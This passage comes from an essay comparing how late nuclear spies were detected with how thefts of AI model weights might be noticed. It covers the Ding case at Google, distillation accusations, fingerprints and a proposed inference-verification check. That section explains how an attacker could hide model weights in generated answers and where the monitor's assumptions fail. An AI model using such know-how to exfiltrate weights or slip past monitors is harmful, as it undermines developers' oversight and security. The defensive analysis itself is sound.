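Fuchs was identified late mainly because the telegrams about him took years to decode. The United States was collecting them in 1944, while he was still passing secrets, but its codebreakers took three years to find the first references to him and two more to recover enough text to identify him. He spied in Britain for about the first two years, and the codebreakers had few telegrams from there.

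The telegram about Hall was just as hard to decrypt, but it contained his real name, so reading it identified him immediately. Official secrecy caused the remaining 45 years of delay.

The W88 investigation failed to identify the source of the leak. American designers quickly recognised the secret figures in the walk-in's document, but too many people and offices had held the same figures. Linking a leak to a person also took years in Peter Lee's case, where the FBI had a suspect but could not yet show what he had disclosed.

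Wen Ho Lee's transfers went unnoticed because nobody examined them properly. The logs linked them to his account from the beginning, so investigators did not need to break a cipher or search for a suspect.

### How long other American spies lasted

Espionage cases outside the nuclear programme often ended sooner. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the Defense Department, analysed 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. She grouped them by the year they began:

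| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Across all three groups, 27 per cent spied for five years or more, while 44 per cent passed nothing or stopped within a year.

These figures measure how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the detection lag if they stopped before they were discovered. Peter Lee's admitted disclosures in 1985 took two days. Koval left the Manhattan Project after about two years, and the FBI uncovered him about eight years later.

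Many of the people in the study also exposed themselves at the start. In the 1980s group, 39 per cent of those whose method is known began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the FBI watched the embassies that spies were most likely to approach. Randy Jeffries took classified pages to the Soviet Military Office, and the FBI saw him arrive. Agents posing as Soviet officials offered to meet him in a hotel and arrested him. The study does not cover the wartime atomic spies, who had more experienced help. PERSEREC, the research centre that compiled the data, keeps cases from before and during the Second World War in a separate database.

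The decline in long spying careers that Herbig calls "heartening" is less encouraging when people who passed nothing are left out. Among those who passed information, the share who spied for at least five years was 40 per cent in the first group, 42 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. The fall from the first group to the second therefore came entirely from more people being caught before they passed anything.

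The later fall may be partly an illusion, because spies who began recently have had less time to be found. Suppose that ten people start spying every year, and that investigators catch five of them after two years and the other five after ten. By the end of 2015, investigators would have caught 120 of the short-term spies who began in 1990 or later, but only 80 of the long-term ones. Long careers would make up 40 per cent of the known cases, although half of all spies had them.

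The database behind *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 people, and the later edition added 36. Some of those 36, such as Marta Velazquez, had begun spying long before 2008 but came to light only after it.

### Is late discovery the rule?

Lists of espionage cases can include only spies who were discovered. Taylor and Snow (2010) say they left undetected traitors out of their study of American spies. Herbig also assumes that more cases exist than the public knows about. Omitting undetected cases makes the delay before discovery look shorter than it is, because the delay in each of those cases is still growing.

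A list of famous cases overrepresents late discoveries, because historians write more about a spy who operated for years at Los Alamos than about a clerk whom the FBI arrested on his first visit to an embassy. Agencies may also have kept some quick successes secret. With eight late discoveries out of ten, adding six quick cases would reduce the late share to half. Counting thefts that have gone undiscovered for at least five years would raise it again. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing from the list.

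The ten cases are not independent tests, either. The same codebreaking programme exposed both Fuchs and Hall, and both discoveries had to wait until its analysts reconstructed the same codebook. Both delays might have been much longer if the KGB had never duplicated its pad pages, or shorter if Igor Gouzenko had worked for the KGB instead of the GRU.

Most known thefts of nuclear secrets were discovered late, but the same may not be true of espionage in general. Even among the people in Herbig's study who passed information, only 36 per cent are known to have spied for five years or more. Nunn May's theft of atomic secrets was discovered within months, though only because a Soviet clerk happened to defect.

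### Which delays monitoring could have shortened

Better monitoring could have removed most of the delay in Wen Ho Lee's case, if the laboratory had employed enough people to follow up the alerts.

A proper background check would have been more useful than monitoring in Koval's case, because it could have revealed his eight years in the Soviet Union.

More codebreakers or earlier cooperation with the FBI might have made it possible to read the telegrams about Fuchs and Hall sooner, but closer monitoring in Los Alamos would not have. The NSA's chronology shows a gap of almost fourteen months between Meredith Gardner's study of cover names and the start of his regular work with the FBI's Robert Lamphere. Even with more codebreakers, the passages enciphered with pad pages that had no duplicates would have remained unreadable.

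A laboratory could not have monitored Peter Lee's conversations in Beijing. It could have questioned him when he returned, but such questions are unlikely to reveal a disclosure by themselves. Lee lied to TRW after his 1997 trip, and the FBI could tell he was lying only because it had other information. Questioning may still deter a scientist from talking or give investigators a false statement to use against him later.

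Nobody has established how the W88 information left, so it is impossible to say what monitoring would have achieved. Computer logs would have recorded nothing if someone copied a paper document or described the warhead in conversation. Good records of who had received each document would not have revealed the loss any earlier, but they could have given investigators a more complete list of possible sources in 1995.

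## What the record implies for noticing a stolen AI model

An AI model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Training may require thousands of expensive chips running for months, but a thief needs only storage and a network connection. The developer still has its own copy and may not notice the theft, just as a weapons laboratory may not notice that an employee has photographed a drawing.

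Most of the ways nuclear spies were exposed have some counterpart for AI developers. Developers can read their own logs, study rivals' models, look for copies in use and hope that somebody abroad reveals the theft. But they have much less time than the weapons laboratories had, because a leading model may be outdated within a year.

### Nineteen months in Google's logs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models, so he was entitled to read confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 files of such documents to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trade secrets in the charges concerned Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them, not model weights.

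Google was logging file transfers out of its network at the time. It also kept a database of log-ins and badge swipes, which automated tools and human analysts checked for signs of trouble. Prosecutors said Ding copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything and did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December.

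Three days later Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing that November as the head of his own start-up. Its investigators searched his network history only after that, and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. They also watched camera footage from the entrance to his building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China.

The uploads were detected about 19 months after the first one and nearly eight months after the last. As in Wen Ho Lee's case, the evidence was in the owner's records all along, but investigators looked for it only after learning something from outside.

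Google could have searched the same history three weeks earlier, on 8 December, when it already knew that Ding had uploaded files without permission. The delay mattered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had signed the statement. A full search of everyone who ever triggers an alert may be impractical, but it is much more manageable for the few employees already caught taking something.

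In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for insufficient evidence of such intent or knowledge, but upheld the trade-secret convictions. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

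It is much less clear what anyone else gained. Ding had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The logs could establish what Ding had uploaded but could not settle this dispute, just as the logs at Los Alamos could not show what had happened to Lee's tapes.

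Model weights should be harder to take unnoticed than Ding's documents. He took more than 2,000 pages, or about six megabytes as plain text. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, more than 150,000 times as much. Few employees have any reason to move that much data off the machines that store it, so a developer could treat every such transfer as an emergency. Lee's file transfers in 1993 were harder to judge because many of his colleagues were moving files for good reasons.

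### Checking what the machines send out

A developer cannot disconnect every machine that holds its weights, because some of them answer customers' questions. Hundreds of gigabytes may leave a company's data centres every day in ordinary traffic. An attacker who gained control of these machines might try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this.

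A fast theft of an AI model would be over before anyone could intervene. If the theft took days or weeks, security staff would have a chance to notice and stop it. A thief who needed months or years might get the complete model only after it had lost its value. A developer can therefore benefit from slowing a thief down even if it never catches him.

The method works because a developer can repeat what its model did. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating how likely each possible token is and using those probabilities to pick one at random. But the computer generates its random numbers from a starting number, called a seed. If the developer records the seed, it can run the model again on a separate, trusted machine and should get almost the same answer. Tiny rounding differences can change a token, but in the experiments they left room for doubt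 at only about 2 per cent of positions. If an answer contains tokens that the trusted machine would hardly ever have produced, somebody may have tampered with the answer, or the system may have a fault.

The check also limits how much information a thief could hide in an answer without being noticed. If the trusted machine would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. Suppose an answer is 1,000 tokens long and the model has 131,072 tokens to choose from. Without the check, each token could carry 17 bits, or 17,000 in total. If the machine would accept two tokens at 20 positions and only one everywhere else, the limit falls to 20 bits, about 0.1 per cent of the amount possible without the check.

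Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models. On the largest, with 30 billion weights, it cut the possible leak to less than 0.5 per cent, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a thief who could otherwise send out a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days.

The paper gives two different false alarm rates, under 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. Per million honest tokens, the first means fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A developer whose models write billions of tokens could not investigate every alarm at either rate. It would have to combine the results into warnings about particular users or machines, and the paper deliberately leaves open how to do this. A poor method could recreate the situation at Los Alamos, where one investigator received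 far more names than he could follow up.

The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs or the trusted machine, that the thief cannot predict which answers the developer will check, and that he has no other way to get the weights out. It would do nothing about an employee who copied the weights from a storage server or a burglar who took the disks.

### When a rival catches up

A developer might also suspect theft because a competitor has suddenly released a much better model. American analysts suspected China of stealing warhead designs for a similar reason, its progress on small warheads, but could not rule out that Chinese scientists had developed them alone. A sudden improvement in an AI model has a third possible explanation, distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

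In distillation, someone sends a stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to give similar answers. Unlike in weight theft, the stronger model's weights never leave the developer's machines, and the new model has different weights. Distillation can transfer particular skills, but it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do.

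In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, that distillation is the core of their development strategy, and that they evaded restrictions by routing requests through intermediaries.

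The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development of AI.

American developers had better evidence of distillation than the quality of Chinese models, because the questions used for it went through their own systems. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. A developer can count such exchanges once it has linked the accounts, but it still has to work out who is behind them, and intermediaries are meant to make that difficult.

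It is harder to say how much distillation contributed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) presents a news agency's review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which describe distillation openly. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train an Alibaba model. An American official said the US government considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

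The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread in China, but they cannot settle this disagreement, because they don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without the American answers. American officials faced the same problem with China's warheads in 1999.

Because there are more innocent or partly innocent explanations, a rival's progress is poor evidence that it has stolen weights. In this invented example, an analyst considers three explanations for a competitor's impressive new model:

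| Explanation | Probability before the release | Chance of such a good model | Probability after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 5% | 90% | 9% |
| Distillation | 45% | 60% | 52% |
| Neither | 50% | 40% | 39% |

The new model is as good as the analyst would expect from a thief, but good models are also fairly likely under the other explanations, so the estimated probability of theft rises only from 5 to 9 per cent.

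Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as methods of detecting and limiting distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A developer that depends on another company's model has to keep asking it questions, which the other company can try to block, but someone who has stolen the weights can keep using them without further contact with the owner.

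### Recognising a copy

If the stolen model appears in public, its developer may be able to recognise it by a model fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that identifies a copy. For example, a developer can train its model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase. If a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, it is very probably running a copy.

The secret answer can help distinguish theft from distillation. A distilled model may pick up its teacher's favourite expressions and some of its mistakes, so a general resemblance is weak evidence of theft. But a distilled model probably wouldn't learn the secret answer unless somebody had happened to ask the teacher for it.

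A thief can train the stolen model further, which may weaken or remove the fingerprint. In 2025 experiments, planted answers could survive ordinary further training, but someone who controlled the copy and knew how such schemes worked could often stop it from giving those answers.

A developer can improve its chances by planting several phrases. If each phrase independently has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of 20 survives is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99.9 per cent. The chance is lower if the thief can remove the phrases together, perhaps by filtering out any answer that does not fit the question.

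The developer could also compare the weights themselves if it obtained part of the stolen file. Weights are better evidence of copying than the handful of American figures in the walk-in's document. If a stranger had a one in a thousand chance of guessing each weight closely enough, the chance of matching 20 of them would be one in 10⁶⁰. A match could also help date the theft, because developers save many versions of a model during training and the theft must have happened after the matching version was saved. The Americans had no such check on the date of the Chinese document.

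A fingerprint in the model's behaviour is useless if the developer cannot query the copy. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk somebody trying the secret phrase that reveals the fingerprint. But an intelligence service could run the model on its own computers to write software or search foreign networks for weaknesses, and no outsider could query it.

A company could also use the stolen model privately to generate training data for a new one. The public would see only the new model, which would look like the product of distillation. If the original developer searched its logs for the fraudulent accounts and found none, it could not easily tell whether the model had been stolen or the accounts were just well hidden.

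A stolen model may be harder to detect than a stolen warhead design because a thief can test the model in a closed building. China could not be sure that its small warheads worked without exploding some of them, and seismometers abroad recorded the explosions.

### The people who know how

A developer can keep its weights on a few closely watched machines, but it cannot confine all its secrets this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. An employee may reveal one in a conversation, at a conference or by leaving it on a screen.

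The nuclear cases are a better guide to the theft of secrets such as training methods than to the theft of weights. A researcher who explained a training method over dinner would leave no more trace at his company than Peter Lee left at Los Alamos when he answered questions in a Beijing hotel room. The experts consulted for the RAND study thought that attacks involving people were highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Better monitoring of large files would not reduce the risk of these attacks much.

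Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know all of it. They present this as a way to prevent leaks, but it could also help investigators trace a leak faster. The W88 investigators struggled partly because the leaked facts had circulated at so many sites. If only twelve people had known a training method before a rival used it, investigators would have a manageable list of possible sources, though they would still have to consider whether the rival had discovered the method independently.

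Such secrecy can lead researchers to repeat each other's mistakes because they cannot discuss their work with colleagues. The strictest protections in the study also limit researchers' travel and communications. The study therefore leaves each organisation to decide which secrets are worth protecting this way.

Someone who studies stolen weights may also learn some of the methods behind them, so the theft may expose part of the developer's research. But someone who learns only the methods still has to find the data and chips to train a model.

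### What a government might hear first

Spies, defectors and intercepted messages could also reveal that a foreign laboratory has an American model. But a company cannot safely count on this, because the government may hear nothing, or may not want to tell the company what it hears.

J. Edgar Hoover warned the Air Force about Theodore Hall without saying how he knew. An intelligence service with a source inside a foreign AI laboratory would have a similar reason to be discreet, because if the American developer suddenly changed its security after a private warning, the foreign laboratory might start looking for an informant.

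A vague warning might still be enough, because an intelligence service could tell a developer which version of a model had leaked, or roughly when, without describing its source. The developer could then search a few weeks of transfer records instead of several years. Igor Gouzenko's papers were so useful partly because they were current, and a defector from an AI laboratory would also be most useful with current information.

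The slower routes to detection would do little to protect a model's commercial value. American codebreakers needed about five years to read the telegram about Hall, and Mitrokhin's notes on Melita Norwood reached Britain more than four decades after her wartime spying. An AI developer that learned of a theft that late would probably have retired the stolen model long before.

A walk-in could reveal a theft sooner, and his evidence could be easier to check. If he brought even a small part of the weights, the developer could compare them with its own. An exact match would not show who had taken them, because all authorised copies would normally be identical. If the developer stored very slightly different copies in different places, it could trace a stolen one to its origin. The W88's owners could not trace the leak this way because every document gave the same figures.

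### Telling somebody else

Developers also have some duties to report a breach. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it. California's frontier AI law, passed the same year, allows 15 days for most reportable incidents. But it requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so they would not have to report a theft with no known victims.

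These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they cannot shorten the period before that, which lasted 19 months in Google's case and seven years or more in the W88 case.

The team at Los Alamos that lost two hard drives in 2000 waited weeks to report the loss, and one official thought whoever had the drives was probably afraid to come forward. An AI company may also worry about its customers, its share price and lawsuits. A confidential report to a government office would carry less of these risks than a public announcement, so the company might be more willing to report a suspicion before it has proof.

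Reports could also help other companies. A thief who has broken into one developer's systems may try the same method on another's, and the second developer can look for the same signs once it has heard about the first incident. Two incidents that look minor separately may be more alarming together. The Next Web reported that the advisory on distillation recommended sharing intelligence across the industry for a similar purpose.

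A duty that carries heavy penalties for breaches companies find, but none for those they miss, gives them a reason not to look very hard. Regulators could weaken that incentive by penalising poor records and late reports more severely than the breach itself.

### How well the comparison fits

One reason to doubt the comparison is that old warhead designs stay useful for much longer than old AI models. The W88 information was still worth investigating after many years, whereas AI developers quickly find ways to train equally good models with less computing power. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the owner notices a theft *t* months later, training an equally good model from scratch will take about 2^(−*t*/8) of the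 computing power it took at the time of the theft.

| If the theft went unnoticed for as long as | Approximate lag | Computing power then needed to match the stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May's, from Angelov's first visit | 7 months | 55% |
| Linwei Ding's | 19 months | 19% |
| Theodore Hall's | 5 years | 0.6% |
| The W88 information, if the document's date is right | 7 years | 0.07% |

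These percentages are only illustrative, since the rate may have changed after 2023 and a model's value does not depend only on the cost of matching it. But they suggest that a leading model would lose almost all its advantage over a lag like Hall's, which was ordinary among the nuclear cases. By the time the owner learned of the theft, the rival could have trained an equally good model with a tiny fraction of the original effort.

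On this view, developers who follow the nuclear record could invest in the wrong things. The United States gained a lot by identifying Klaus Fuchs in 1949, even though he had begun spying eight years earlier. An AI developer that discovered a theft after a similar delay would gain much less, so it should concentrate on stopping a transfer within minutes or hours. It also has better tools for this than any wartime laboratory had. The weights are in one very large file, computers control every network route out, and the developer can count the bytes sent over each one.

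A thief can also benefit from stolen weights much sooner than from a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union needed about four years to get from Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb to a test, but someone with enough suitable chips could start using a stolen model within days. Even if the theft were detected after seven months, which is quick compared with the nuclear cases, the thief could have used the model for nearly all of that time.

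The comparison still holds in some important ways. Ding was an authorised user, like Fuchs and Lee, and his employer's records did not help until somebody had a reason to search them. A developer with excellent logs may still miss a theft if its staff are used to false alarms. It also cannot learn from its own machines what a thief does with a private copy.

A model may also remain dangerous after it has lost its commercial value. If a stolen model can help people break into computer networks, it will still have that ability after the company that owns it releases a better one. Defenders may have fixed many of the weaknesses it could find, perhaps with the help of newer models, but others will remain. A government might therefore want to know about a theft that no longer matters much to the company's profits.

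Discovering a theft late would also be useful if the thief still had access. He could copy each new model as the developer finished it, so someone who discovered the first theft even two years late might prevent the next one. Investigators identified Fuchs too late to protect the plutonium bomb, but he was still in charge of theoretical physics at Harwell.
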